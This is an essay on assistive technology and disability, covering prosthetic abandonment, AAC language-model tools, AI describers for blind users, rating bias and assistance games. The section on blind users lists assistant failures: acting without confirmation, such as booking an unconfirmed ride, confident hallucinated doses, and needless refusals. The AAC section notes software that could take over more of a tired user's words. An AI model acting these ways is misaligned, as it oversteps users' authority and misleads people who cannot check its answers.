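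Claims that a device is useless also need testing. The Austrian company behind Innomake, a €3,200 shoe-mounted obstacle detector, says that disabled people took part in every stage of its development, and one of the company's founders has impaired vision. Jackson and co-authors remain sceptical because designers still decide whom to consult and what to ask. Their concern about the process is fair, but only experience with the shoes can show whether blind people find them useful.

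### The dispute over cochlear implants

A cochlear implant turns sound into electrical signals that stimulate the hearing nerve. Many Deaf people, who capitalize the word, see themselves as members of a community with its own language and culture rather than as patients who need treatment. Shew quotes the poet Jillian Weise, who complains that hearing people want deaf people to give up their language and consider themselves cured, yet would be offended if anyone asked them to learn to sign.

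Supporters of implants reply that the devices give many people useful access to speech, and that children who receive one early learn spoken language more easily. If parents wait until a child can decide, she may therefore lose some of the benefit. But a child who gets an implant and doesn't learn sign language may have trouble communicating if the implant works poorly for her. Parents can reduce this risk by choosing both, although some clinicians have discouraged signing.

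A deaf adult can decide for herself whether to get an implant, and we can infer little from her choice about what another deaf person should do. The decision is harder when parents make it for a baby. The Dutch girl whose parents gave her a prosthetic arm could stop wearing it at 13 and lose little, but a child who misses early access to a language cannot easily make up for it later.

### Independence, interdependence or authority

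These disputes are partly about what assistance is for. Designers have traditionally aimed for independence, but in 2018 Bennett, Brady and Branham proposed interdependence as a complementary goal. According to Jang and colleagues, designers following the interdependence framework should consider how people, technologies and surroundings rely on one another, and recognise that disabled people give help as well as receive it. Bennett and colleagues also challenge the habit of ranking people by ability.

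But help from others isn't always welcome. One woman told Shinohara and Wobbrock that when she asked for help too often, she felt people stopped seeing her as herself and saw only a disabled person. She might prefer a device that let her manage alone, even if her friends were happy to help.

Jang and colleagues propose a third goal, "relational sovereignty", the recognised authority to decide whether to act alone or with others, and on what terms. The table gives examples from the research they reviewed.

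| | Others set the terms | Others respect the user's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Acting alone | People who don't speak aloud in social virtual reality are isolated by platforms designed around speech | A person with a chronic illness can withdraw to rest without losing future support |
| Acting with others | A family waits months for an insurer to approve a child's device | A person who stutters can signal "I'm not done" in a video meeting, and the others wait |

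For Jang and colleagues, progress means moving from the left column to the right, whichever row a person is in. They cite research in which some wheelchair users preferred to have a carer do a task because using a device wasn't worth the effort. Jang and colleagues would ask whether the user had chosen this arrangement and could change it, whereas a designer who aimed only for independence would count it as a failure.

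The researchers chose papers for their detailed accounts of social experience and interpreted them using existing theories. Their framework explains why the same kind of help can please one person and humiliate another, but it doesn't show how many disabled people would put authority ahead of independence. Some people may care more about getting dinner quickly than about deciding how it arrives.

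One person's authority can also limit another's. People who stutter helped design meeting software that would make fluent speakers wait before talking again. This could give someone who stutters time to finish, but it would restrict everyone else, including another disabled person who might need to interrupt. Jang and colleagues suggest that groups agree on such rules, but this doesn't resolve what to do when they can't agree.

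## Do AI tools for disabled people meet the same problems?

AI tools have several of the problems that lead people to give up prosthetic arms. A language model can spare a person most of the work of typing a sentence, but she has to read its suggestions, and possibly none of them will sound like her. AI tools also add a problem of trust that prosthetics hardly have. A blind person who asks an app to describe a photograph, for example, has to decide whether to believe the answer. Many disabled people have nevertheless taken up AI quickly, including some who don't trust it.

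### From seven letters to a sentence

People speak English at up to 190 words a minute, but those who type with their eyes usually manage fewer than 10, according to *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024). People who step through the letters with a switch average about 1.7 words a minute, according to *‘What I Think about When I Type about Talking’* (Waller, Griffiths and Kristensson, 2025). Waller and colleagues add that a pause of more than three seconds creates an awkward silence.

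Many AAC devices already predict the next word, but large language models can predict whole sentences. Cai and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, built a system called SpeakFaster in which the user types only the first letter of each word. For example, the user types "ishpitb" to say "I saw him playing in the bedroom". The software sends these letters and the conversation so far to a language model, which returns the five most likely sentences. If one is right, the user selects it and the device speaks it aloud.

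If a suggestion has one wrong word, such as "backyard" instead of "bedroom", she selects that word and picks another that starts with the same letter. If no suggestion is close, she spells out part of a word, such as "bedr", and the model makes new suggestions. She can always type the whole sentence instead.

The model learned to do this from about 1.8 million examples, each with an abbreviation, the full sentence and usually the conversation before it. In simulations, the model could work out about two-thirds of short sentences from the initials alone when it had the earlier conversation, but only about half as many when it didn't. The device therefore works best when it records what is said to its user by other people, who may not want to be recorded.

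### How much typing and time it saves

Researchers usually calculate the keystroke saving rate like this:

saving rate = 1 − (keystrokes made ÷ characters in the finished text)

The sentence about the bedroom has 32 characters, counting spaces. Typing seven letters and making one selection takes eight keystrokes, a saving of 1 − 8/32, or 75%. If the user has to replace "backyard", she selects the sentence, the wrong word and the right word, then tells the device to speak. These four selections and the seven letters make 11 keystrokes, which lowers the saving to 66%. Cai and colleagues count selections like these as keystrokes, and leaving them out would overstate the saving.

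In simulations of a user who never made a mistake, SpeakFaster saved up to 66% of keystrokes, compared with 48% for an ordinary predictive keyboard. Two men with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses the body, saved only 32% to 36% when they used it to type with their eyes.

The savings in time are different again, because users have to read the suggestions. One of the men needed about four seconds for each keystroke, but 13 to 21 seconds on average to choose a sentence from the list. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication for Users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the same paper, reports that his speed on scripted sentences rose from 4.05 to 6.54 words a minute. At those speeds, the sentence about the bedroom would take him about 59 seconds instead of 95, compared with about two seconds for a person speaking aloud.

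The researchers also tested 19 people without disabilities, who typed on a tablet by hand. These participants saved far more keystrokes with SpeakFaster than with the ordinary keyboard, but were about 10% slower on average when they made up their own replies. Tapping a key took them only about half a second, so reading the list of suggestions took more time than it saved. As with prosthetic arms, people who manage well without the help gain less from it.

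The evidence that SpeakFaster helps its intended users comes from two men in 2021 and 2022. The second was 29% faster with it than in his everyday typing, but he entered only 27 phrases, all in test conversations with a researcher. A current model would probably include the right sentence in its list of suggestions more often, but the user would still have to find it there.

### Whose words are they?

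A suggested sentence can fit the conversation and still be wrong for the speaker. For example, a friend might ask a man who types with his eyes whether he enjoyed a concert. He wants to say "bloody marvellous", but his device suggests "Yes, it was really good". The suggestion means nearly the same thing, and typing his own words could take half a minute. If he accepts it, his friend gets a quick answer but doesn't hear the way he talks.

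Language models are prone to this because they favour likely wording. *Adapting Large Language Models for Character-based Augmentative and Alternative Communication* (2025) adds that what AAC users want to write can differ from the text models usually learn from.

*The less I type, the better* (Valencia, Cave and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of language models in AAC. Twelve AAC users tried live suggestions for extending short replies, answering questions about their lives and asking for help. They thought the suggestions could save time and effort, but wanted them to reflect their own style. *Aging Up AAC* (2024) describes the same users as enthusiastic but cautious, and worried about AI "undermining autonomy". Models have improved greatly since then, but writing better English doesn't by itself make a model's suggestions sound like a particular person.

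People's priorities change when timing matters. For *Why So Serious?* (2024), researchers led by an AAC user designed four AI interfaces for making jokes during a conversation. The five AAC users who tried them were willing to give up some control for speed, since a joke doesn't work if it comes a minute late. The same person might not want to give up that control when breaking bad news to a friend. *Me, Myself, and My Voice* (2026) defines agency in AAC conversation as being able to take part on time, remain the author of one's words and be recognisable as oneself.

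One remedy is to train the model on the user's own messages. *I, Robot?* (2025), a first-person study of such a model, explains that generic suggestions leave AAC users with a lot of editing, which a personal model should reduce. But it warns that a model can misrepresent people by amplifying parts of their identity. For example, it could put swear words in every sentence for a woman who swears only now and then.

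Waller and colleagues built a simpler prototype, GenieTalk. It predicts single words, but the only whole sentences it offers are ones the user has typed before. If it offers "I went home last night in a taxi", the user can keep the first five words and add a new ending about her cat. Waller, who sometimes uses AAC herself, said it was the first time she felt she was "communicating with my voice, not with someone else's text". She helped create GenieTalk, so other users might be less impressed. A system that reuses old sentences also can't help much with a new thought.

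Waller and colleagues also explain why many people abandon prediction and go back to typing every letter. Learning a new feature takes effort, the gain is uncertain, and a software update may undo it. Waller and colleagues therefore consider it rational for people to refuse. Even experienced users sometimes retype a whole story for a new listener when their device has it stored, because to retrieve it they would have to stop composing, remember that it was there and look for it. The prosthesis wearers who used only two or three of their hand's functions made a similar choice. Waller and colleagues did not measure how many people abandon prediction, so we can't compare the rates.

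### What to measure besides speed

A device that produces "Yes, it was really good" in five seconds scores well on words per minute. Frisch, Wade and colleagues (2026) argue in *It's Complicated* that a high typing speed can hide a loss of voice or autonomy. They list six things evaluators should consider, and the table pairs each with some of the measures they propose.

| What matters to the user | Possible measures |
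|---|---|
| Speed and accuracy | How often the user corrects a suggestion, and whether the message achieved its purpose |
| Physical and mental effort | Number of switch presses per selection, and questionnaires about workload |
| Sounding the way they want | The user's rating of whether the voice feels like an extension of themselves |
| Adapting to different people and places | Interviews about the user's situations, then tests of how well the device suits each one |
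| Getting a turn in conversation | Delay between wanting to speak and signalling it, and interviews with the other people present |
| Changing abilities | Diaries in which the user records whether each adjustment helped |

They also warn against relying on tests in which people copy set phrases, because in real life people have to think of what to say. The SpeakFaster results support this. The 19 people who typed by hand were about 13% faster with the system in scripted conversations but slower in unscripted ones, so an evaluator who ran only the scripted test would have reached the wrong conclusion.

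Some of the proposed measures have weaknesses. Frisch and colleagues propose that a language model could judge whether a suggestion preserves the user's meaning. The model might well accept "really good" for "bloody marvellous", the substitution the man objected to. Keeping a diary is also a lot of work for someone who types two words a minute.

Accepted suggestions are also hard to interpret. Frisch and colleagues expect people to accept longer predictions as they tire, and propose that a device could then offer more of them. An exhausted user may want this, but if the software treats every acceptance as approval, it could learn to choose more of her words when she is least able to object. The researchers have not yet tested their proposed AI features with AAC users, and they recommend designing any such feature with those users.

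Other people's reactions matter with AI tools, as they do with canes and hearing aids. Listeners may wrongly assume that the AI, not the user, is deciding what to say. They could then take her less seriously when she produces a fluent sentence, even if she chose every word.

### When the user can't see the mistake

An AAC user can usually read a suggestion before the device speaks it, but a blind person who asks an app about a photograph often can't check the answer against the picture. Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should treat this difficulty as an alignment problem. They define accessibility alignment as how well an assistant's goals, its behaviour and the way developers evaluate it fit the abilities and circumstances of blind and visually impaired people.

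Hu and colleagues collected 778 tasks from 417 publications published between 2012 and 2025. Reading accounted for 293 tasks and getting around safely for 253. The others involved handling objects and appliances, or answering questions about the user's surroundings. These counts reflect what researchers have worked on, which may differ from what blind people most want. They also don't measure how often AI fails at any of the tasks. For that, Hu and colleagues rely on earlier tests and on an argument about the conditions in which blind people use these tools.

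Hu and colleagues identify four such conditions. The output is hard to check, and a mistake can have serious consequences, for instance at a road crossing. Listening to a description takes attention the person may need for traffic. The camera can also expose private things, such as medical papers or the inside of a home. They then describe four ways an assistant can fail.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
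| Silent failure | The assistant gives a wrong answer with no sign of doubt |
| Overconfident hallucination | It fills in the blurred part of a prescription label with a plausible guess |
| Miscalibrated autonomy | It books a ride to a place it has not confirmed, or asks needless questions about a trivial choice |
| Cognitive overload | It gives a long description while the user is crossing a road |

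The categories overlap, since a hallucinated dose is also a silent failure if the user never finds out. Miscalibrated autonomy is the closest to the unwanted automation in robot arms, where people also wanted the machine to do some steps on its own and ask them about others. None of the four failures covers privacy, although privacy is one of the four conditions.

Privacy needs separate attention. *I Don’t Trust it, but I Use it* (Johnson, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind man, referred to as Thomas, who avoids using AI to read some documents because he doesn't know what is on them. He can't tell whether a letter is private until it has been read to him, so he may ask a person he trusts to read it instead.

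To prevent these failures, Hu and colleagues propose a three-stage pipeline. Before building the assistant, designers write down its task and limits, what counts as success, how it will communicate, what it must do when uncertain, which data it may collect and how much it may decide alone. Before release, they test it for the failures they have decided are unacceptable and check that the user can stop it at any time. After release, they record near misses and users' corrections, retest the dangerous cases with every update, and withdraw any update that makes the assistant less safe.

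The pipeline is still a proposal, and Hu and colleagues leave its validation to future work. Its last stage has a gap, because users can only correct mistakes they notice. Developers would need another way to find the rest, such as having sighted people check a sample of answers with the users' permission.

### Reading a medicine label

Developers commonly test text-reading software by the share of characters or words it gets right. On a medicine label, this measure counts a mistake in the manufacturer's address as much as one in the dose. Hu and colleagues would instead measure errors in critical fields, such as dose, frequency and drug interactions, and reward an assistant for declining to answer when it can't read them.

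In a hypothetical test, two apps read the doses on 100 labels. App A states a dose even when the number is unclear, while App B prompts the user to take another photograph or consult a pharmacist.

| | App A | App B |
|---|---|---|
| Words read correctly | 99% | 97% |
| Correct doses stated | 90 | 87 |
| Wrong doses stated | 10 | 1 |
| Refusals to state a dose | 0 | 12 |

App A has the higher average accuracy, but ten of its users hear the wrong dose. Suppose App B would have misread nine of the 12 labels it refused. Its refusals then have a precision of 75%, because nine of the 12 were justified. Their recall is 90%, because App B refused nine of the ten labels it would have misread.

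Evaluators need both precision and recall. An app that refused every label would never state a wrong dose and would have perfect recall, but its precision would be only 10% and it would be useless. Even App B's three needless refusals could make a user photograph a curved bottle again without knowing what was wrong with the first picture, or wait until the pharmacy opens.

### The cost of checking

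Prosthetics have no close counterpart to this problem. Wearers of myoelectric hands have to watch them, which is tiring, but they know at once when the hand drops a cup. A blind person who hears "two tablets" instead of "one tablet" may not notice the mistake. AAC users fall somewhere in between. They can check a suggested sentence, but one SpeakFaster user took as long to choose from the list as to make several keystrokes.

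Johnson and colleagues held focus groups with 20 disabled people in the United States, six of them blind or visually impaired. Participants checked AI answers in many ways. Some asked a second AI tool or searched Google. One woman asked her doctor the same health questions during appointments, without mentioning the AI. Another participant, Thomas, asked sighted people when he needed to be certain. He had worried that an app might tell him a banknote was a 20 when it was a 200.

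All of these checks take time or depend on someone else. A blind man may use an image description app so that he doesn't have to ask his neighbour to read his letters. If he still has to ask the neighbour whether the app was right, he gains little. Another participant pointed out that people with little energy may skip the check because they "just need to do something really quick". Someone with brain fog may also lose track of which answers she has already checked.

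### Would better models or better interfaces be enough?

Hu and colleagues consider the objection that general progress in AI will solve these problems without special effort. They reply that an assistant can get better at most tasks and still be unsuitable for people who can't check its work, and that making it more confident and autonomous may even make these problems worse.

This reply is only partly convincing. A model that misreads fewer labels harms fewer people, whatever its developers intended. Thomas found Be My AI, an image describer, much less stressful than Seeing AI because its descriptions included what was wrong with his photographs, such as his thumb covering the camera. Earlier, he had kept taking the same picture without knowing why it failed.

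But greater accuracy also makes each check less worthwhile. If an app is wrong once in 100 answers and a check takes 30 seconds, a user will spend 50 minutes on checks for every mistake she catches. If it is wrong once in 1,000, she will spend more than eight hours. She would sensibly stop checking, and the remaining mistakes would go unnoticed. A missed mistake hardly matters on a restaurant menu, but for medicines she would still need the app to flag doubtful answers.

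Hu and colleagues argue that many accessibility failures begin before the interface, when the assistant sets its level of confidence or selects an action. A large "stop" button, for example, doesn't help a user who has no reason to press it. Their argument responds to the other objection, that accessibility is a problem of interface design, to be solved with better screen-reader support and clearer menus.

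Some failures look like interface problems, though. A blind designer in the focus groups, whom Johnson and colleagues call Nicole, sent an AI tool a screenshot of a form and asked which items she had selected. It told her they were the ones with red check marks. "Hey, genius, you're talking to a blind person," she replied. The model had apparently read the form correctly but described it in a way she couldn't use. She sometimes had to remind it that she was blind, a form of control burden. A saved setting might fix much of this.

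Much of the evidence on errors that Hu and colleagues cite is also out of date. In one study, blind people tried ChatGPT's live video chat and found it more reliable in still scenes than in moving ones. In another, ChatGPT-4o often gave wrong directions over short distances, including when it should have recognised that it had too little information. Newer models have since replaced those tested, so the results are a poor guide to how often today's assistants make mistakes, but checking an answer without sight is difficult whatever the model's age.

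Smart glasses make it easier to ask about what is nearby, since the user doesn't have to aim a phone. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey published in August, lists scene description, text reading and product identification among their uses for blind people. It recommends letting wearers control what the glasses remember and the detail, pace and volume of the feedback, and giving carers only the access they need. Its list of uses doesn't show how often the glasses misread a label, or how many people still wear them after a year.

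### Why people use AI they don't trust

Disabled people have many reasons to use these tools despite their faults. *Accessibility Considerations in the Development of an AI Action Plan* (2025), a response to a US government consultation, describes rapid uptake in almost all accessibility communities. It cites studies of several groups but gives no adoption rates. In the focus groups, 17 of the 20 participants used generative AI. This wasn't a condition of taking part, but people who volunteer to discuss AI may be unusually likely to use it, so we can't infer from the figure how common its use is among disabled people in general.

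The tools can help them substantially. Creating visual prototypes had been an obstacle in Nicole's work for years, and she can now generate them from written instructions. A student used AI to transcribe classes on Zoom after her school failed to provide transcripts, and thought she might otherwise have had to retake the course. Thomas has ChatGPT read documents aloud in Spanish and uses it to translate for his mother.

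No participant trusted AI unconditionally. One called it "a means to an end" in a world that is mostly inaccessible. Johnson and colleagues conclude that people often keep using AI because they have no good alternative. Petrie and colleagues similarly found that people may need a device without wanting it. Some participants limited the risk by using AI only for low-stakes tasks or by giving a false name. Others couldn't afford the paid versions, and one avoided tools that charge per query because she couldn't predict the cost.

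For some people, AI help is easier to accept than human help. One participant appreciated her helpers but said that relying on them made her "feel more disabled". A chatbot that answered in Spanish felt like company to her. Another participant no longer had to explain an unfamiliar device to a nervous assistant. A chatbot can also help someone in private, whereas prosthetic arms and canes can draw stares.

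AI can also pressure people to sound like everyone else. A neurodivergent participant whom Johnson and colleagues call Lex began running her emails through ChatGPT after a professor yelled at her for being unprofessional. She found it validating to feel understood by the software when people didn't understand her. It also protected her from further reprimands, but only by changing how she wrote, so her professors had no need to become more tolerant. A dyslexic man who writes in slang and abbreviations, however, was glad to get polished answers without changing his own style.

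Other participants found that the tools misrepresented them. A Black woman with diabetes received health information that didn't seem to apply to her until she specified her race and disability. A Deaf woman who mainly uses American Sign Language found AI tools awkward because they require speech or text, and English is her second language. These complaints resemble those of people whose prosthetic arms don't suit their bodies or the work they do. Unlike them, AI users can sometimes correct the tool by explaining themselves at length, but that takes effort and means disclosing personal information.

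Three participants didn't use generative AI. One objected to the energy and water it consumes and to the secrecy of the companies behind it, and another feared misuse of personal information. Making an assistant faster or more accurate would not address these concerns. Some regular users shared them, including Lex, who said of the tools, "I do need them at this point."

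## What can designers infer from use and non-use?

Lex kept using AI tools that she had doubts about, while Young gave up a bionic hand that worked. The tools may have given Lex what she valued, and the hand may have failed to do so for Young, but designers can't establish either from use or non-use alone.

### From stopping to values

The inference from "she stopped using it" to "its designers misjudged what she values" has four steps, and each can fail.

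| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| She stopped using the device | She replaced it with a newer model, or still uses it for one job a week |
| Something about the device made her stop | She recovered, or nobody nearby could repair it |
| Her decision reflects what she values | She wanted to keep it, but nobody had taught her to use it |
| The designers had the wrong goal | They had the right goal, but the socket gave her sores |

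A man might stop using his prosthetic hand because the socket gives him sores. He values comfort, so in one sense the hand did not serve his values. But its designers may have been right that he wanted a stronger grip, and a better socket might bring him back. If he had stopped because he wanted people to see his arm as it is, no socket would help. The same distinction applies to AI systems, which may pursue the wrong goal or pursue the right one badly.

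Designers rarely have the records to tell these cases apart. Petrie and colleagues note that the only record of an abandoned device is typically a narrative account, sometimes given long after the event. By then, a man who stopped using his prosthetic hand because it was away for repair may mainly remember how well he managed without it.

Non-use is still some evidence that a device doesn't suit what its user values. Suppose a designer thinks there is a 50% chance that a prosthetic hand suits a particular woman. If it suits her, there is a 30% chance that she will stop wearing it anyway because of sores, costs or repairs. If it doesn't, the chance is 60%. When the designer learns that she has stopped, the probability that the hand doesn't suit her rises from 50% to 67% (0.6 ÷ 0.9). Since there is still a 33% chance that it does suit her, the designer has good reason to ask why she stopped,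 but not enough reason to redesign the hand.

Continued use can be even weaker evidence. A woman who can't feed herself might keep a feeding robot she dislikes because otherwise she has to wait for a caregiver. Suppose she has a 95% chance of keeping a robot that suits her and an 85% chance of keeping one that doesn't. Learning that she kept it raises the probability that it suits her only from 50% to 53%.

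### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways dissatisfied customers respond. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change the product, which he called voice. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (Hirschman, 1980), an essay following up his 1970 book of the same name, describes the information from voice as "rich and detailed" compared with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit".

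Hirschman argues that complaints matter most when producers don't yet know how to meet a need. His example is day care for small children, which parents wanted before anyone had clear standards for doing it well. In such cases, he thinks the main task is to educate the producer. Bionic hands and AI speech tools seem similar, since their makers are still finding out what users want from them.

The maker of a prosthesis may not notice when a customer stops using it. Young's Bebionic had already been sold when she stopped wearing it, so putting it in a drawer cost Ottobock nothing, whereas a cancelled subscription reduces a company's revenue.

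Complaining takes time and effort, which Hirschman considers its main disadvantage. Some disabled people need much more of both. Someone who types with her eyes at 10 words a minute would need 10 minutes to write a 100-word complaint. Companies may therefore receive the fewest complaints from the people whose devices work worst.

The most demanding customers may be the first to leave, and a company that loses them also loses their complaints. In a line from his 1970 book, quoted by the blogger Jake Seliger, Hirschman links the rapid exit of "highly quality-conscious customers" to the availability of better but more expensive substitutes.

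BGR's *Why Are People Getting Rid Of ChatGPT* reports that uninstalls of the app jumped by more than 295% in March 2026, after OpenAI made a deal with the US government. An engineer who saw only the uninstall count might have looked for a fault in the model, when many people were objecting to the company's conduct. The percentage also doesn't show what share of users left, because it measures only the increase in uninstalls.

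Other ChatGPT users campaigned to keep GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorts their reasons into seven types, including trust and emotional support, the lack of an equivalent alternative, and public concerns such as accessibility. Counting how often people selected the old model would not have revealed these reasons. But people who join a campaign probably care more than most, so their reasons don't show what the typical user wanted.

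### When only the remaining users give feedback

Companies mostly collect ratings from people who still use their product, which can make the worse of two versions look better. In the following invented example, 100 people receive each version of an assistant.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| People who stay | 60 | 90 |
| Their average rating, out of 5 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| People who leave | 40 | 10 |
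| The rating they would give | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Average over all 100 | 3.30 | 3.71 |

The average rating over everyone is the share who stay times their rating, plus the share who leave times theirs. For version A, that is 0.6 × 4.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 3.30. A developer who surveyed only the remaining users would choose A, although B has the higher average across everyone who received it. Version A's rating among remaining users is high partly because the people who disliked it left.

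The developer probably won't know what ratings the people who left would have given, but she can calculate what ratings would change the result. Version A would match B's overall average only if the 40 people who left it rated it about 2.5 on average. She could then contact a few of them to find out whether that is plausible.

The overall average isn't enough to decide which version to offer, either. If the 40 can easily move to something that suits them, A may be worth keeping for the 60 who love it. If they have no alternative, B is probably the better choice.

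Logs from AI tools suggest that this bias is real. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) analyses how people use Asta, which finds and summarises research papers. First-time users who hit an error had a 10% chance of returning, compared with 53% for those whose first attempt succeeded. If 20 of 100 new users hit an error, about 2 of them would return, along with about 42 of the other 80. A survey of returning users would then find that fewer than 5% had hit an error on their first attempt, compared with 20% of all new users.

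*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) measured the sentiment of developers' prompts to an AI coding tool over four weeks, then checked who was still using it in the next four. Developers who returned had mostly written neutral prompts, while those who didn't return had written negative ones more often. They may have left for other reasons, such as finishing a project, but a company that surveyed only the returning developers would have missed many of the frustrated ones.

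The same bias can enter an AI model's training. Developers commonly show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They train software to predict these choices, then adjust the model to produce answers the software predicts people will prefer. If the raters are current users, the preferences of people who have stopped using the model don't affect its training. Each round of training could make the model suit its remaining users better and everyone else less well.

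Paid raters don't fully solve this problem. They may include people who would have left, but they judge answers one at a time and don't have to keep using the assistant. A paid rater might approve a bland sentence that an AAC user would hate to say to a friend.

Users' ratings also leave out people who never started using a tool, so a developer can't learn from the ratings how to serve them. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults who don't use chatbots why they don't, 83% said they were not interested, 79% were concerned about their personal information and 76% didn't trust the answers to be accurate. More than half said they didn't know how to use chatbots.

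### Machines that are unsure what people want

Some AI researchers want machines to treat behaviour as uncertain evidence of what a person wants. Their main mathematical model is the assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines as a game between a person and a machine. The person knows the value of θ (theta), a quantity that describes what she wants, but the machine has only a probability for each possible value. They observe each other's actions and receive the same reward, which depends on θ, so the machine does better if it learns what she wants.

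In their example, a person and a machine make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She makes two items first, and then the machine makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she thinks only about her own turn, she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her. The machine concludes that she prefers staples, but can't tell by how much, and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, her own items are worth 1.00, but the machine concludes that she values both about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her own turn is then worth 0.02 less to her, and the machine's is worth about 4 more.

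People who know that a machine is learning from them have reason to behave differently, and a machine that doesn't account for this will draw wrong inferences about them. Suppose a woman knows that her prosthetic hand records how long she wears it, and she fears that her insurer will stop paying for repairs if she rarely wears it. She might leave it on at her desk all day. A machine that relied only on that record would wrongly infer that the hand helped her with office work.

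In simulations of a related task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also found that the machine learned best when it expected people to act on their wishes fairly reliably but not perfectly. It learned nothing from people's actions when it expected them to be random, and when it expected them to be perfect, too many different wishes could explain the same action.

When a woman takes off her prosthesis, a machine built on these principles could ask her which of several explanations was right, but it could consider only the explanations its designers had included. If they had left out sores, it might infer that she disliked the grips. The original model also assumes that what the person wants is fixed and that she knows it from the start, but Young wanted the Bebionic in 2018 and only later worked out why.

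Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the best joint plan assumes someone can program both players to follow it, which isn't possible with a person.

Researchers have since extended the theory. Earlier assistance games typically described a person's goals with ten or fewer numbers, whereas *AssistanceZero* (2025) tackles a Minecraft-like building task with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) proves that when a person and a machine interact repeatedly, efficient algorithms can approach at least 63% of the best achievable reward, and that none can guarantee more unless a standard computer science assumption is false. These results make θ easier to learn, but they don't show that any θ can describe what a person values.

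### Are preferences a good stand-in for values?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences are a poor substitute for values. Part of their case concerns how machines infer preferences from choices. A common model assumes that people usually choose what is best for them but sometimes make mistakes:

probability of a choice ∝ exp(β × value of the choice)

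The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β (beta) measures how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always picks it.

Suppose a woman wears her prosthesis on 27% of mornings. If β is 1, the model implies that going without it is worth 1 unit more to her than wearing it. If β is 0.5, the same log implies a difference of 2 units. The log is equally consistent with a mild preference that she follows carefully and a strong one that she follows carelessly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also cite a result showing that favouring simpler explanations isn't enough for a machine to rule out that someone is trying to get what she wants least.

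They suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A machine would then give more weight to decisions people had thought about for longer. Young's decision to stop wearing her hand would count for more after she had written an essay about it than on the morning after her party.

Their deeper objection is that a preference ranks options but leaves out the reasons for the ranking. One woman may leave her prosthesis at home because it is heavy, and another because she doesn't want to hide her arm. A lighter prosthesis would change only the first woman's mind. The veterans who preferred a slow joystick to a faster automatic arm may have wanted independence, or just enjoyed a task they had practised. A designer who knew only their preference couldn't predict what they would choose at home.

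Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person evaluates each option by several standards, such as comfort, usefulness and appearance, weighs these against one another as far as she can, and then decides. Sometimes she can't complete the weighing. A prosthetic hook might make cooking easier while a lifelike hand spares her from being stared at, and she may be unable to say which she prefers. This differs from finding them equally good, in which case making the hook slightly lighter would settle the matter.

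They conclude that developers should align an AI system with standards that suit its social role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system should agree on those standards. This would let an assistant refuse to exploit a preference that its user would regret. But insurers and clinics also have a stake in prosthetic arms, and they might agree that a good assistant should urge people to wear them. Though a woman's preferences may be an imperfect guide to her values, they are her own rather than an insurer's or a clinic's.

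### Adaptive preferences

Designers who look beyond users' stated preferences may decide that they know better than the users. Philosophers have long disagreed about when this is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being* (2026) traces the dispute to Jon Elster's use of Aesop's fable, in which a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they must be sour. Elster called preferences like the fox's adaptive because they form in response to limited options. Some philosophers and psychologists suspect that disabled people who say their lives are going well have adapted their preferences in the same way.

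Elizabeth Barnes, a philosopher of disability, rejects this. In *Precis of The Minority Body*, she summarises her view that physical disability by itself makes a life neither better nor worse, although it can do either in combination with other things. She argues that dismissing disabled people's positive accounts as adaptive is usually a form of testimonial injustice, which means treating a speaker as less credible because she belongs to a stigmatised group.

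Stephen Campbell and Joseph Stramondo, reviewing her book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, give two further replies. First, if having fewer options made people's satisfaction suspect, we would also have to doubt men's satisfaction with their lives, since men can't become pregnant. Second, the charge assumes that disabled people are worse off, which is the point in dispute.

Campbell and Stramondo agree with much of this, but worry that the last reply also counts against Barnes. If critics can't assume that disabled people's preferences are adaptive, Barnes can't assume that they aren't. People's satisfaction might then not count as evidence for either side. Excluding it seems too strict, since we normally believe people about their own lives unless we have a specific reason not to.

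Surveys give some support to both sides. Most disabled people report a high quality of life, much higher than non-disabled people expect. But a 2023 review by Avram Hiller, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that in most studies disabled people rate their quality of life somewhat lower than non-disabled people rate theirs, and much lower for certain disabilities. Hiller still found strong evidence that most disabled people have good lives.

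Adaptation can also be a real improvement. People who become disabled may lower their goals or get used to discomfort, but they may also learn skills. The Dutch teenager who tied her shoelaces more easily without her prosthesis wasn't consoling herself for something she couldn't have. Designers can check whether an adaptation is an improvement by asking what people do as well as how satisfied they are. Connie Panzarino, who was mostly paralysed and could swallow only puréed food, wrote that she ran a therapy practice and took her blender to dinner with friends.

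Barnes's argument is about disabled people's lives, not their devices. A designer can believe a man who says his life is good and still suspect that he rates his wheelchair highly because he has never tried a better one. She should then offer him another to try, and accept his answer if he prefers his own. She should be just as willing to doubt a non-disabled customer who is satisfied with a bad phone.

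### Where the comparison with AI tools fails

Designers can infer less from someone abandoning an AI assistant than from someone abandoning a prosthetic arm. A clinician often chooses the arm and an insurer may pay for it, whereas most people choose an AI assistant themselves and can try one for little or nothing. Someone who tries a chatbot for an afternoon and never returns has given up much less than someone who stops wearing an arm that took months to fit. Phillips and Zhao found that people more often abandoned assistive devices that had been easy to get, and chatbots are very easy to get.

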